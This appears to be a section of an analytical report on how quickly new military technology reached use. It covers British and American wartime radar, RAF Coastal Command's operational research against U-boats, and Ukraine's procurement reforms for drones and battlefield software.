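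| Microwave submarine search | March 1941 | April 1942 | May 1943 | 13 | 13 |
| H2S | November 1941 | January 1943 | February 1944 | 14 | 13 |

Based on these dates, the microwave sets came into use nearly three times as fast as the coastal chain. The last column is less informative, because the chain could not affect an air campaign until Germany began one. For the two microwave systems, scale-up took about as long as getting from first test to first use, even at the height of the war.

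The threefold difference exaggerates the effect of war. The chain was the first radar system the RAF had ever used, and it needed tall masts, new buildings and a reporting organisation that nobody had designed before. The microwave sets went into aircraft that already existed, in air forces that already had radar operators. Far more people also worked on the microwave sets. Britain budgeted for 10 scientific officers and some 26 assistants at Bawdsey in 1936, while the Radiation Laboratory grew from about 20 scientists to a staff of nearly 4,000.

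Some microwave projects were also slower. The radar for aiming anti-aircraft guns, one of the two that the British proposed in October 1940, was tracking an aircraft automatically by the end of May 1941 but was not ready for service until mid-1943. It had to work with a new computing device and power-driven guns. It took about two years to go from a working test to service, not much less than the coastal chain took.

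### How OSRD shortened the path

The biggest saving was in the time taken to place an order. The US Navy installed a practical radar on the battleship *New York* in December 1938 and liked it, but took ten months to order six sets. In 1941 it signed a production contract for microwave sets within seven weeks of the first one operating on the *Semmes*. The United States was still at peace, but it was rearming quickly and expected to fight.

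OSRD and the committee that preceded it also let work start before the paperwork was finished. Research at the Radiation Laboratory began several months before MIT had a final contract. In the summer of 1940 the committee surveyed American universities to find out what staff and equipment each had, and it preferred contractors who needed the fewest new people or buildings. Gross and Sampat describe the radar programme as mostly sequential, with one large laboratory repeatedly improving the same basic technology. The magnetron had already settled the choice of technology, so radar did not need competing approaches like those in the atomic programme.

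The Army and Navy each assigned permanent liaison officers to the laboratory and lent it aircraft. Across OSRD, such officers passed on what the forces needed, helped arrange field tests and eased the handover to manufacturers. The services kept replacing the officers, a problem OSRD never entirely solved.

The Radiation Laboratory also built small batches by hand while manufacturers prepared for mass production. The ten B-18s got their sets this way. In June 1943 the American Eighth Air Force, which was bombing Germany from England by day, needed a way to bomb through the winter cloud. The laboratory had been flying an experimental set that used even shorter waves than H2S and gave a sharper picture. It agreed to build 20 of them, enough for 12 aircraft and spares, while two large companies worked on the production version. The aircraft flew their first raid on 3 November, four and a half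 months after the request. Factory-made sets and newly trained crews began to arrive in March 1944, so the handmade batch gave the Eighth Air Force radar four months sooner, for most of the winter.

Twelve aircraft could matter because each led a formation of 60 bombers, which released their bombs on its signal. In December 1943 the force dropped more bombs than in any earlier month, whereas bad weather had kept it on the ground the previous December. A few radar sets can therefore sometimes affect a campaign if many aircraft share them. However, bombing by radar was much less accurate than bombing by eye, and the success of the first raid was partly luck. The radar was also an improved version of a set the British were already using, so four and a half months is closer to the time needed for an update than to a full fielding lag.

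OSRD sent scientists to the front with the equipment. Military testers working alone often misused a new device or drew the wrong conclusions from it, according to Gross and Sampat. The scientists were there to stop troops from giving up on a set after a few early faults or using it for a job it could not do. They also worked out operating procedures and trained operators and repair crews. This work mattered more for radar than for penicillin or the atomic bomb, which fitted fairly easily into what armed forces already did.

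### What proved harder than expected

The Radiation Laboratory's staff at first expected production to be simple. They would build a "breadboard" model, a working set with its parts laid out for convenience, and a company would copy it in quantity. But few companies had the experience to make radar, and those that did were busy with other war work. Hundreds of subcontractors made the parts. Manufacturers had to train engineers, design special tools, get test equipment and, in some cases, invent new ways to pack the sets for shipping.

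The laboratory and the companies gradually found a better method, in which a company sent its engineers to the laboratory to learn about the device and prepare drawings, and they made and tested prototypes before setting up a production line. In the last years of the war, manufacturers' engineers often joined a project at the start, and the scientists stayed with it through the design of the production version. Even then, the technology was improving so fast that factories often had to make major changes in the middle of a production run.

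Getting a radar from a working model to the production line could take six months or more. The laboratory's night-fighter radar impressed the Air Corps enough that it went to a large company for production engineering before the end of May 1941, but after Pearl Harbor it was still only about to enter production. The US Navy began developing an improved submarine-search set in February 1942 and had a pre-production model flying in a blimp by July. Factory sets appeared the following January, after another six months, about as long as the model had taken to develop, despite what the Joint Board calls a "superhuman effort" by the engineers.

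After Pearl Harbor the US government lifted practically all limits on funds for radar production and training, but skilled workers and high-quality electrical materials remained scarce, so committees had to decide which sets to make first. By July 1945 the American forces had received about $2.7 billion worth of radar, some 27 times what OSRD committed to radar research at MIT. Not all of that equipment came from the MIT laboratory's designs, but the ratio roughly indicates how much larger the industrial task was than the scientific one.

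The coastal chain's success may also have slowed the move to radar for attack. The Joint Board complained that the Battle of Britain had led people to think of radar as a tool for static defence, so that even radar's supporters were late to see its value in attack. By January 1943, more than two years after the Radiation Laboratory opened, American factories had delivered almost no radar designed mainly for attack, apart from some sets for naval guns and for hunting submarines.

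Installing a radar set was often much quicker than learning to use it. In August 1939 the Air Ministry asked for 30 aircraft to be fitted with an early 1.5-metre radar within 30 days, and all 30 had it before the end of September. But to catch bombers at night, the RAF also had to develop a technique for ground controllers to guide each fighter to within a few miles of its target, where the crew switched to their own radar. Bomber crews using H2S radar found it hard to match the shapes on their screens to real towns, and failed to identify even Hamburg and Wilhelmshaven in some raids in the spring of 1943. Photographs of the screen would have helped, but security rules banned crews from taking them over enemy territory until the end of that year. An American crew's error in navigating by radar led bombers to attack Switzerland.

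### How much came before the war?

Almost all the work on Britain's coastal radar chain came before the war. Britain took 40 months to get from the first experiments to five stations in continuous operation, and those five covered little more than the Thames estuary. If it had started when war broke out in September 1939 and worked at the same pace, it would not have had them until January 1943. To have them by August 1940, when the Battle of Britain began 11 months into the war, it would have needed to work more than three and a half times as fast. Even the Radiation Laboratory, which started with the magnetron and had far more money than the researchers at Orfordness, took 17 months from its opening to the first use of its sets in combat.

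The American B-18 squadron was in action four months after Pearl Harbor, but 13 of the 17 months since the laboratory opened had passed before the attack. By then the laboratory had flown its radar sets, tested them at sea and begun working with manufacturers. The United States was not yet at war during those 13 months, but it was already using emergency methods and the results of Britain's wartime research. The war abroad and the expectation of joining it had much of the effect that a declaration of war might have had.

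The United States had also fielded older, longer-wave radar before it entered the war. The Army began using a set to watch the approaches to the Panama Canal in October 1940, and by December 1941 the Navy had radar on key ships. But the United States had no organisation for using radar like the one Britain had been practising with since 1936. On the morning of the attack on Pearl Harbor, operators of an Army radar on Oahu detected the approaching Japanese aircraft, but the officer who took their call assumed they were American bombers.

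Both countries drew on even earlier research. American physicists had been measuring the height of an electrically charged layer of the atmosphere since 1925 by timing radio pulses, and Watson-Watt's proposal resembled their method.

Gross and Sampat are cautious about generalizing from OSRD because it had an almost unlimited budget, military customers who could say what they needed, and a public that largely agreed on the goal. American politics is more divided now, and research is spread across thousands of firms and nearly 300 universities, compared with hundreds of firms and dozens of universities in OSRD's time. They think OSRD's methods suit an acute crisis with many urgent problems, and that so much coordination could do harm in other circumstances. Bush also warned against carrying wartime methods into peacetime.

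Their study is mainly about how to organise research, so it cannot settle how far OSRD shortened the fielding lag. Nobody ran the same radar programme without OSRD for comparison, and the threat, the magnetron and the rush of scientists into war work would have sped things up under almost any management. The case for OSRD's methods is strongest where the dates show the effect of a single method, as with the 20 handmade bombing sets. Today's larger research system might shorten the early stages further, but it would do less for production, where the radar programme had its worst delays.

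## How did operational research make new equipment work?

New equipment can reach the front in quantity and still achieve little. By 1941 the aircraft of RAF Coastal Command, which protected British shipping, carried depth charges, and some carried radar for finding submarines. Yet in 215 attacks on German U-boats they had sunk only two for certain, according to the historian Baxter. Either the crews needed better weapons or they were using the existing ones badly, and no single crew saw enough attacks to tell which. British scientists working inside military headquarters studied the records of recent fighting and found many cases where equipment was being used badly. Their work was called operational research, the scientific study of operations in progress to find better ways of using forces and equipment.

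### From Bawdsey to the United States

Operational research began with the filter room for radar reports. Britain's coastal stations measured an aircraft's distance to within a mile or two, but an error in the direction could put it up to 20 miles from its true position. In 1938 a team at the Bawdsey research station found it best to rely on the distances. Staff drew a circle around each of two stations, with the measured distance as its radius, and the aircraft was where the circles crossed. The team also found that RAF staff who had watched the radar screens for two or three hours a day for six months did better than the scientists, who had less practice. The Air Ministry's history dates the term "operational research" to the air exercises of summer 1938 and, with some hesitation, credits it to A. P. Rowe, who ran Bawdsey.

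After the 1939 exercises, Hugh Dowding asked for the team to stay at Fighter Command permanently. It went on to analyse almost every failure to intercept a daylight raid. In the autumn of 1940 Anti-Aircraft Command took on the physicist Patrick Blackett, whose group spent the night raids at gun sites around London. They found that sloping ground and nearby metal huts were distorting the readings of the new gun-aiming radar, even when the set was perfectly adjusted. The remedy was to lay wire netting over the ground around the receiver.

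Blackett moved to Coastal Command in March 1941, and its research section opened in June. The section averaged 16 members, including physicists, mathematicians and biologists, according to Lancaster University's *Background*. Bomber Command formed a section that September, the Admiralty followed in January 1942, and the RAF in the Middle East did so a month later. By March 1945 the RAF's commands had 200 scientific officers doing this work.

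American forces adopted operational research in 1942. A paper by Blackett inspired the US Navy to set up a group to study U-boat warfare, although the Navy's chief, Admiral Ernest King, rebuffed British efforts to share their experience of fighting U-boats, as HistoryNet recounts. In October the US Eighth Air Force formed an operational research section, which Bomber Command's scientists trained. The Operations Research Group's *ORG Summary Report* (1945) records that the Navy's scientists later worked on its own submarines, amphibious landings and defence against suicide attacks. Philip Morse, who led the Navy's group, was shown a room full of reports on U-boat attacks, but his team first spent a week working out a mathematical theory of search. Blackett's group, by contrast, usually started with the numbers and looked for a theory afterwards, if at all.

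### The depth-charge setting

A depth charge explodes at a preset depth. Aircraft dropped several in a line, called a stick. *Blackett's War*, McCue's review of Stephen Budiansky's book of the same name, explains the early settings. Aircraft arrived overhead an average of 50 seconds after a U-boat disappeared, and planners estimated how deep the boat could dive in that time. Crews therefore set their charges for 100 to 150 feet. They also spread them widely, because the boat could have moved in any direction.

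E. J. Williams, a physicist in Blackett's section, realised that the average U-boat was not worth attacking. At 8 knots a submerged boat can travel about 200 feet in 15 seconds and 675 feet in 50 seconds, so the area where it might be grows about elevenfold between those times. A 250-pound depth charge was lethal only within 15 to 20 feet. Even if the charge exploded at the right depth, an attacking crew would have needed great luck to hit a boat that had been under for 50 seconds.

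Crews had their best chance against U-boats that dived late. In about 40 per cent of attacks, the U-boat was still visible or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds. Williams estimated that such a boat was potentially about ten times more important as a target than one that had been under for longer. But the charges were set to explode at 100 feet and killed only within 20 feet, so they could not sink these easier targets, which were still less than 80 feet down. The setting suited deeper boats, which crews could hardly ever hit.

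Williams recommended setting depth charges to explode at 25 feet and dropping them in a tighter pattern. He predicted that this would raise the share of attacks that sank a U-boat from 1 or 2 per cent to between 10 and 20 per cent. In a tactical instruction, Coastal Command also told pilots that they should not usually attack a U-boat that would have been underwater for more than 30 seconds when the charges exploded.

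The Admiralty's anti-submarine committee accepted Williams's report in the summer of 1941. Baxter writes that the depth setting was first changed to 50 feet, but according to the Air Ministry's history, no charge could then be made to explode shallower than 100 feet. Both accounts agree that the 25-foot setting required a new firing device, which arrived in the summer of 1942, so adoption took about a year from the report. An earlier paper had pointed out in December 1939 that many U-boats were on or near the surface when attacked, two and a half years before the 25-foot setting became available.

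The results improved a great deal, but not all at once.

| Period | Attacks that sank the U-boat | Main changes by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 2–3% | Setting still too deep |
| End of 1942 | 7% | 25-foot setting and a stronger explosive |
| July–October 1943 | 30% | Wider spacing and better aim |
| 1944 | About 40% | Further training and experience |

Most of these figures cover attacks on visible U-boats, but the one for 1942 may cover all attacks, so the rise from 1942 to 1943 is probably somewhat smaller than it looks.

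Baxter shows that from April 1942 Coastal Command was receiving depth charges filled with Torpex, which was about 50 per cent more powerful under water than the old filling. Blackett himself had pressed for Torpex, but he later wrote that captured U-boat crews had credited the British with a powerful new explosive when all they had done was change the depth setting. The British had in fact done both. A modest increase in a charge's lethal radius is valuable because the volume of water in which it kills grows with the cube of the radius, so a radius 20 per cent larger gives a volume about 73 per cent larger (1.2³ ≈ 1.73).

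However, crews had both the new setting and the new explosive by the end of 1942, and the rate was still only 7 per cent. Air Marshal Philip Joubert, the head of Coastal Command, had hoped for 20 per cent. He blamed the charge and asked for a 600-pound bomb, but the scientists thought the problem was poor aim. Crews estimated their average error at about 20 yards, and the Air Staff believed them.

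Photographs showed errors of 50 to 60 yards along the line of attack. Instructors had taught crews to aim ahead of a moving U-boat, but the crews aimed too far ahead, and the average stick of depth charges fell about 60 yards in front of the conning tower. The section also recommended spacing the charges 100 feet apart instead of 36, because a longer stick is more likely to catch the target when the aim is poor. It calculated that this would raise the success rate from 19 to 26 per cent of attacks, and Coastal Command adopted the change in March 1943. The new spacing in effect reversed part of the scientists' own advice, since Williams had recommended a tighter pattern in 1941, before they could measure how badly crews aimed.

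German decisions also helped Coastal Command. In the spring and summer of 1943 many U-boats stayed on the surface to fight back with their guns. Coastal Command lost aircraft to them, but the surfaced boats were easier targets. Blackett's claim that the depth setting explains the improvement is too strong, because nobody can separate its effect from all these changes. Without it, though, good aim would have been wasted on surfaced boats.

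### White paint

The case of the white aircraft began with a sum on the back of an envelope. In April 1941 Blackett visited the naval headquarters in Liverpool, where a wall map showed the estimated positions of the U-boats. He knew how many hours Coastal Command was flying and where, so he could work out how many boats its crews should have seen. In 1942 Williams turned this kind of sum into a general equation:

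sightings = U-boats on the surface per square mile × aircraft speed × hours flown × width of sea searched

Suppose there is one surfaced U-boat per 10,000 square miles, and aircraft fly a total of 100 hours at 120 miles an hour, each searching a strip 10 miles wide. They cover 120,000 square miles and should see 12 boats. If they see only three, they are in effect searching a strip 2.5 miles wide, and something is wrong with the lookouts, the radar or the aircraft.

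Blackett calculated that aircraft should have sighted four times as many U-boats as they did, according to *Paint it White*, Smithsonian magazine's extract from Budiansky's book. The most likely explanation was that most U-boats saw the aircraft first and dived. Attack reports supported this, as the boat was already diving in nearly 40 per cent of sightings and only its periscope was showing in another 20 per cent.

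An RAF officer then asked Blackett what colour the aircraft were. Most were black, because they were night bombers painted to hide from searchlights. By day, U-boat lookouts saw their undersides against the sky. The only light that reaches an underside is reflected from the sea, and this light is about a twentieth as bright as the light of an overcast sky. Even a perfectly white aircraft therefore looks dark from below, but a black one looks much darker.

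Coastal Command experimented with painting the undersides of some aircraft white in September 1941, and white was standard for daytime patrols by December, eight months after Blackett's calculation. Tests suggested that a white aircraft could get about 20 per cent closer before a lookout saw it, and that its crew would catch 40 per cent more U-boats on the surface. Lancaster University's *Aircraft Camouflage* warns that the test conditions were very poor. Williams expected 30 per cent more sightings and sinkings.

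*Paint it White* claims a larger effect, saying that the paint and other improvements cut the flying time per sighting from 700 hours to 350 by the summer of 1941. The trials did not start until September, so the other improvements must have caused nearly all of that drop. The idea was also not entirely the scientists' own, since one of Coastal Command's groups had already asked in the spring of 1941 for permission to paint its aircraft light blue underneath.

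### Keeping the mechanics busy

Coastal Command never had enough suitable aircraft, so it asked its operational research section how to get more flying out of those it had. Squadrons normally tried to keep as many aircraft as possible ready to fly. Cecil Gordon, a biologist in the section, saw that this was the wrong aim, because a squadron could keep all its aircraft ready by never flying them. Over a long period, the amount of maintenance work a squadron could do limited how much it flew, and aircraft that stood ready without flying gave the mechanics nothing to do.

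The section tested this on No. 502 Squadron. On each day of suitable weather, it added one more flight to the programme, until at least one aircraft was always waiting for a mechanic, which meant the maintenance staff were fully employed. One observer noted the state of every aircraft each half-hour. The section also tracked the men's work to see whether any trade, such as electricians, was holding up the rest.

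In three of the trial's five months, the squadron flew 61 per cent more per aircraft than its previous best, and 79 per cent more than the best average of any squadron over a single period. It made few changes to the maintenance organisation beyond keeping it busy. The section produced its main report on the method in November 1942, and more than a year later, at the start of 1944, the Air Ministry brought Gordon in to extend the method to the whole RAF.

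### What the scientists needed

In a 1941 note, Blackett set out how an operational research section should work. The most useful records, such as signals, track charts and combat reports, were too secret to leave the operations rooms, so the scientists had to go to them. He also wanted each section to be part of the command it served. In the RAF, each section's head answered to the commander-in-chief. Harold Larnder, who led the sections at Fighter Command and then Coastal Command, compared this position to a court jester's, because scientists' drafts could include criticisms that nobody else could safely make.

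Operational research suffered when scientists were separated from the staff they advised. In 1943 Fighter Command's operational research section moved a few miles from headquarters, away from the operations and intelligence staff, and its work soon got worse. At Coastal Command, no scientist attended the meeting that chose to develop Joubert's 600-pound bomb. By the end of the war, Coastal Command's crews had used the bomb in 28 attacks and the Torpex charge in 1,170. The bomb sank only one U-boat in 1943.

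The scientists also needed many attacks to study. An anti-submarine crew attacked a U-boat about once in 500 hours of flying, and Walton estimates that each chance to attack took at least 55,000 hours of labour, including maintenance. Bomber crews often could not tell where their depth charges had fallen, whereas the pilot of an FPV drone watches the approach through its camera. Even in the summer of 1943, only about a quarter of attacks yielded photographs good enough to measure.

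With so few results, it was easy to draw the wrong conclusion. Blackett's note gives the example of a weapon that experts rate as 50 per cent better than another but that has had two successes in combat to the other's four. If the two weapons were equally good and crews used them equally often, six successes would split four to two, or more unevenly, about 69 per cent of the time. The result is therefore almost no evidence of which weapon is better. A squadron that relied on its own experience would often have had even fewer results to judge by.

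Many of the best recommendations did not require new factories. At the Admiralty, Blackett found that the number of ships a convoy lost hardly depended on its size, so large convoys lost a smaller share of their ships. Another analyst later worked out why. Escorts guard the edge of a convoy while merchant ships fill its interior, and doubling a convoy's width makes room for about four times as many ships but only doubles the edge. The Royal Navy had preferred smaller convoys, but it took Blackett's advice to use larger ones, and McCue credits the change with a dramatic fall in losses.

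The table compares how long some of Coastal Command's changes took. The dates are approximate, and each starting point is the earliest finding or formal request on record.

| Change | Finding or request | In use | Interval | What it required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White undersides | April 1941 | December 1941 | 8 months | Paint |
| 25-foot setting | Summer 1941 | July 1942 | About a year | A new firing device |
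| Torpex | September 1941 | April 1942 | 7 months to first deliveries | A scarce explosive |
| Wider spacing | Winter of 1942–43 | March 1943 | A few months | New instructions |
| Planned maintenance | November 1942 | Early 1944, when the RAF began to extend it | Over a year | New ways of running squadrons |

Changes that depended on industry were slow to reach everyone. The first Torpex supply filled only about 260 charges a month, because Bomber Command wanted the main ingredient for its own bombs and a new plant would take at least a year. But the slowest change in the table, maintenance scheduling, needed no new equipment. It was much harder to carry out than an instruction to space charges differently, because squadrons had to change how they planned their flying and staffing, and the section had to help design the administrative system for it.

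### Officers who disagreed

Most senior commanders came to value their scientists, and several wanted to keep them after the war, but there was plenty of friction. The sections' heads were junior in rank to many of the officers they advised. At Transport Command, technical officers welcomed the section's reports on maintenance, but some senior officers thought the section was going beyond its job. Air Vice-Marshal Donald Bennett, who led the Pathfinder Force, complained that scientists started with a conclusion and then tried to prove it.

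The scientists made mistakes. Coastal Command's section put a good deal of work into an unofficial low-level bombsight that failed. In 1941 the section was pessimistic about another design, which came into use two years later and proved to be the only successful visual sight for low-level attacks.

The most serious disagreement was over strategy. Blackett and Williams wanted more long-range aircraft to hunt U-boats crossing the Bay of Biscay, even if that meant fewer for bombing Germany. John Slessor, who succeeded Joubert in February 1943, later called operational research essential to any modern air force, but objected to the idea that anyone could forecast a battle "by doing sums". In March he strengthened the Bay patrols without taking aircraft from the bombing campaign. Between May and early August, aircraft sank 28 U-boats in and around the Bay, and McCue judges that the scientists'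 forecasts were more right than wrong. Still, their figures had little influence on how Britain divided its bombers. This fits Rosen's view that in war it is easier to learn whether a weapon hits than whether the hits are winning the war.

The Air Ministry's history claims that the German armed forces had no equivalent of operational research, and blames the gap between Nazi ideology and the way scientists think. It quotes the British scientist J. D. Bernal, who thought this lack had contributed to Germany's defeat. Both were judging a beaten enemy, and Bernal had helped pioneer the method, so their explanation deserves some caution. But there is separate evidence from the U-boat war. Walton notes that Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, did not ask scientists and engineers for ways to improve them until the summer of 1943, when he was already losing. By then Coastal Command's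 operational research section had been at work for two years.

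## How did Ukraine shorten the time to field drones and software?

In Ukraine, drone pilots often tell engineers directly what is going wrong, whereas Coastal Command's scientists worked it out from records kept at a headquarters. Some engineers work close to the front, and the government has removed or shortened most of the steps between a pilot's complaint and a better drone. These changes have cut the fielding lag for small drones from years to weeks or months, although some of the most quoted figures measure something other than this lag.

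Ukraine made most of the changes that shortened the time to field drones and software after the full-scale invasion of February 2022 had put the state's survival in doubt. Although the country had been at war in the Donbas since 2014, its procurement system kept its Soviet character until 2022, according to *How Ukraine Rebuilt Its Military Acquisition System Around Commercial Technology*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS. Between 2014 and 2020, industry met only 13 per cent of the General Staff's requests for new or upgraded equipment. About a fifth of the research projects running in 2020 were at least 20 years old. Private companies were making drones before the invasion, but in tiny numbers.

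### From a complaint to a new drone

Under Ukraine's old system, the General Staff decided what the forces needed, and each set of requirements took three to six months. Now units can take problems directly to manufacturers. For example, if Russian jammers switch to an FPV drone unit's radio frequency and its pilots start losing their picture a few hundred metres short of the target, the pilots can call the manufacturer. They can also go through Brave1, a government programme that brings together units, companies and investors and runs hackathons on problems from the front. CSIS's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, based on more than 50 interviews, finds that units describe the problem and leave the technical solution to the engineers, which lets more companies compete to solve it.

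The company usually pays for the redesign itself and shows the military a working prototype. Brave1 gives some grants for less mature ideas. Andriy Hrytseniuk, the head of Brave1, told RBC-Ukraine (2026) that these range from 500,000 to 8 million hryvnias (roughly $11,000 to $180,000) and that the total is barely noticeable next to what the state spends on finished drones. Brave1 also helps rewrite rules that get in the way, and Hrytseniuk counts more than 50 amended cabinet resolutions and six amended laws. Companies told CSIS that going from concept to prototype now takes between a few weeks and six months.

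The new version then needs approval. Before 2022, a weapon had to pass factory tests and state trials before a military commission, receive a NATO stock number (codification) and then get permission for use, which took one to two years in total. Since the invasion, a new system has needed only the final permission, which allows limited use in combat, and a drone can get through testing and approval in as little as two weeks. The permission is valid only in wartime, and officials expect every system to go through the full procedure once the fighting stops.

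The government relaxed the rules again in 2026. Until then, a product could not be codified unless a state customer had confirmed a need for it, which made it hard to codify inventions that nobody had requested. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification* announces that this condition has been removed. Manufacturers now approve their own technical specifications, and for drones and front-line electronic warfare equipment, the maker's quality certificate replaces state inspection. The danger is that companies will certify bad products. The ministry says they bear full responsibility for quality, and a unit that gets a bad batch can buy from another company next time.

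Early in the invasion, the military could not buy FPV drones through official channels because its equipment lists had no name for them. Volunteers raised the money and bought them instead. In 2023 the government set up a separate budget for commercial drones, with simpler rules and a different agency in charge, and kept the old system for tanks and missiles. By 2025 almost 700 front-line units could buy drones directly from an approved list.

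Much of this buying now happens on DOT-Chain Defence, an online marketplace that opened in July 2025. Units choose what to buy with their share of the state budget, and the Defence Procurement Agency signs the contracts and pays the manufacturers. The marketplace began with 12 brigades and now serves more than 500 units, according to LB.ua's *It Used to Be a Closed Club* (2026), an interview with the head of the project. Two years earlier, units mostly took what their superiors allocated to them.

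Units can also earn drones through a programme called Army of Drones Bonus, which gives them points for confirmed hits. They spend the points on Brave1 Market, a second online shop, which passes orders to DOT-Chain. One scale, published in *How DOT-Chain Defence is changing rules of game for Ukraine's drone industry*, gives 40 points for a tank and 6 for an infantryman. Hrytseniuk says that units have been spending points worth about 5 billion hryvnias (some $110 million) a month since the spring of 2026. Delo.ua reports that in August the shop began letting units specify the radio link, camera and payload they want. The unit in the example could therefore order a drone that uses another frequency.

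The points direct drones to the units that use them best, and manufacturers learn from sales which models work. The points also give crews a reason to document every attack, which produces the kind of record that Coastal Command's scientists were short of. The drawback, as Rosen described, is that hits are easier to count than their effect on the campaign. A crew that spends the night dropping mines on a likely approach route may do more good than one that chases a damaged tank, and the state has to keep adjusting the point values if it wants crews to do both.

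By November 2026 the average wait for delivery was eight days for a product in stock and a month and a half for one made to order, according to h.ua's *DOT-Chain Defence* (2026). When the marketplace opened, the Defence Procurement Agency (2025) said that its first drones had arrived in less than two weeks, more than four times faster than under the standard procedure. That implies a standard wait of about two months. Arsen Zhumadilov, the agency's director, said in August 2025 that the difference matters because units need drones tuned to one frequency today and another tomorrow.

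Bereziuk reports in *The Ministry of Defense has simplified the rules for using drones* that the ministry has also dropped several rules for drones that were designed for crewed aircraft. Operators of small drones no longer need an aviation medical examination, and their own commander can authorise them to fly. Most types of drone no longer have to be entered in the register of state aircraft. These changes reduce the paperwork, but training a good pilot still takes time.

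The table compares the old system with the new one. The figures come mostly from CSIS, with h.ua's delivery times in the last row.

| Stage | All weapons, before 2022 | Mostly drones, since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 3–6 months | Weeks to a few months |
| Concept and prototype | 3–20 years | A few weeks to 6 months |
| Testing and approval | 1–2 years | As little as 2 weeks |
| Contract, production and delivery | 2.5–6 years | 8 days from stock, about 6 weeks to order |

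A fielding lag starts with a workable prototype, so it covers only the last two rows. Before 2022 they totaled three and a half to eight years. Now a new drone that is approved in two weeks but still has to be manufactured can reach a unit in about two months. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, also found a two-month interval, though they measured from a need at the front to a mass-produced FPV drone.

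The improvement is smaller than the table suggests, because the old figures include missiles and armoured vehicles, which take longer to build than a quadcopter under any rules. A fairer comparison for those is the Palyanitsa, a Ukrainian cruise missile that went from concept to prototype in a year and a half during the war. That was fast by Ukrainian standards, but the project probably drew on existing expertise in engines and rockets.

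### A move back towards central buying

In late 2026, military units buy many drones through the DOT-Chain marketplace, but these are still a minority of Ukraine's drones. By November, DOT-Chain had delivered more than 1.5 million drones and other items, worth over 100 billion hryvnias. Mukhina (2026), in *What do front-line units pick most from Ukraine's unique 1,800-item weapons store?*, puts the total at more than $2 billion. Yet only one in five of the drones bought by the Defence Procurement Agency went through the marketplace. The ministry had planned to move 70 per cent of drone procurement there in 2026, according to Censor.NET's *DOT-Chain Defence to become the primary platform for UAV procurement*. The two percentages may cover slightly different purchases or periods, but that would not explain such a wide gap.

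The ministry has meanwhile begun to buy drones through competitive tenders. Kostenko (2026) reports that the first, in June, was for a record number of medium-range strike drones. The tender specified performance rather than a product. LB.ua says that the lowest price is now the main criterion. Buying this way could save a lot of money on mature designs that many companies can make. It is less suitable for equipment that changes every few weeks, because the winner has to supply what the ministry specified even if the enemy has since found a way to stop it.

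Tenders also bring back a source of delay familiar from peacetime, disputes over specifications. In the summer of 2026, the fifth year of the war, the agency announced its first tender for fibre-optic FPV drones. The manufacturer General Cherry complained that the specification might have been written around a particular product, and went to court. A prominent volunteer fundraiser accused the company of trying to sabotage the purchase. LB.ua's *Scandal over the Fibre-Optic Drone Tender* (2026) reports that the tender will go ahead.

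The reforms took years. Ukraine created the separate drone budget about a year into the full-scale invasion, opened the marketplace after more than three years and made its latest change to codification after about four. Its experience suggests that a government at war may remove the worst bureaucratic obstacles early but will keep finding others, whereas Steckler expects a total war to remove most of them quickly.

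Some rules stayed in place because nobody had got round to changing them. In early 2023 the volunteer organisation Dignitas Ukraine invented a mobile workshop for repairing drones. Its chief executive, Lyuba Shipovich, told The Strategist that certification took nine months, even though Dignitas had written the criteria.

### What the cycle estimates measure

The Strategist also gives the best-known figures for the speed of the drone war. In 2022 a new battlefield technology lasted about seven months before something replaced it. This useful life fell to five or six months in 2023, three or four in 2024 and four to six weeks by early 2025. A short useful life is not in itself an achievement, because it means either that the enemy finds an answer quickly or that one's own side finds something better. The Strategist does not explain where the figures come from, so they are best read as the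 impression of well-informed people.

Two estimates published by CEPA, another Washington think tank, are a little longer. Samuel Bendett, an expert on Russian drones, concluded in the summer of 2025 that both sides were developing new drones and defences against them on a cycle of two weeks to three months. The journalist David Kirichenko thought that a few months was typical but a few weeks was possible. Both are estimates of how long each side takes to develop its next drone or defence, which should be close to the useful life of the previous one if the two sides keep pace.

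A short useful life makes delivery time much more important. If a version works for six weeks, a unit that receives it eight days after ordering can use it for most of that time, but a unit that waits six weeks for the factory to make it gets almost no use from it. Products made to order on DOT-Chain take about a month and a half, so ordering them would be pointless if whole drones had a useful life of four to six weeks. That figure must refer mainly to frequencies, software settings and small components, many of which a unit's own technicians can change.

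This is why it helps to separate software updates, changes to hardware and wholly new classes of system.

| Kind of change | Example | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Software | New navigation or targeting functions for an existing drone | Weeks |
| Hardware | Major changes to long-range strike drones | 4–6 weeks |
| Hardware | Thermal cameras on small drones, late 2025 | About 2 months |
| New class | Fibre-optic FPV drones, from prototype to mass production | 2–3 years |
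| New class | Interceptor drones, from proposal to large-scale use | At least 2 years |

In October 2025, Russian forces began to advance in vehicles under thick fog, which blinded the ordinary cameras on most Ukrainian drones, and in early November they drove into the city of Pokrovsk. Ukraine responded by fitting a significant share of its small drones with thermal cameras, which detect heat. Russia's average gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day at the start of December and fell to four by the end of the month. CEPA credits the cameras for this decline. They surely helped, but other causes, such as Russia's heavy losses that month, may also have contributed.

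Interceptor drones, which chase and destroy other drones, took much longer. In *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army that draws on 38 interviews, Molloy recounts that in about 2023 a Ukrainian instructor suggested using small drones to hunt enemy drones in the air, and the soldiers thought it impossible. In February 2024 a Ukrainian unit brought down a fixed-wing drone with an FPV drone for the first time. By September 2025 interceptors were proving successful, but Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, was still asking for more crews, more trained operators, and better weapons and radars. An interceptor may get new software every few weeks, but Ukraine's forces took years to acquire interceptors in large numbers and learn to use them.

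Remote piloting falls in between. Interceptor pilots used to sit beside their antennas, where Russian drones could find them. In mid-2025 Brave1 began promoting technology that lets a pilot fly from a distant bunker over a network. A year later, Hrytseniuk said it had become standard for interceptors and was spreading to bombers and medium-range strike drones.

### Delta and the speed of software

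Software is the fastest of these to change because it needs no factory. A developer can send a new version to every tablet or drone that can run it, and withdraw it if it fails. CSIS's government sources said entirely new capabilities appeared within weeks on equipment that units already had.

The most important military software in Ukraine is probably Delta, a battle-management system that combines reports from drones, satellites and other sources into a shared picture of the battlefield. Volunteers from the group Aerorozvidka helped create it. Honcharuk, who worked with the group, writes in *Winning Time* (2026) that its guiding idea was to send information to the people who act on it instead of keeping it inside headquarters. Volunteers also started Kropyva, a similar tool for artillery crews.

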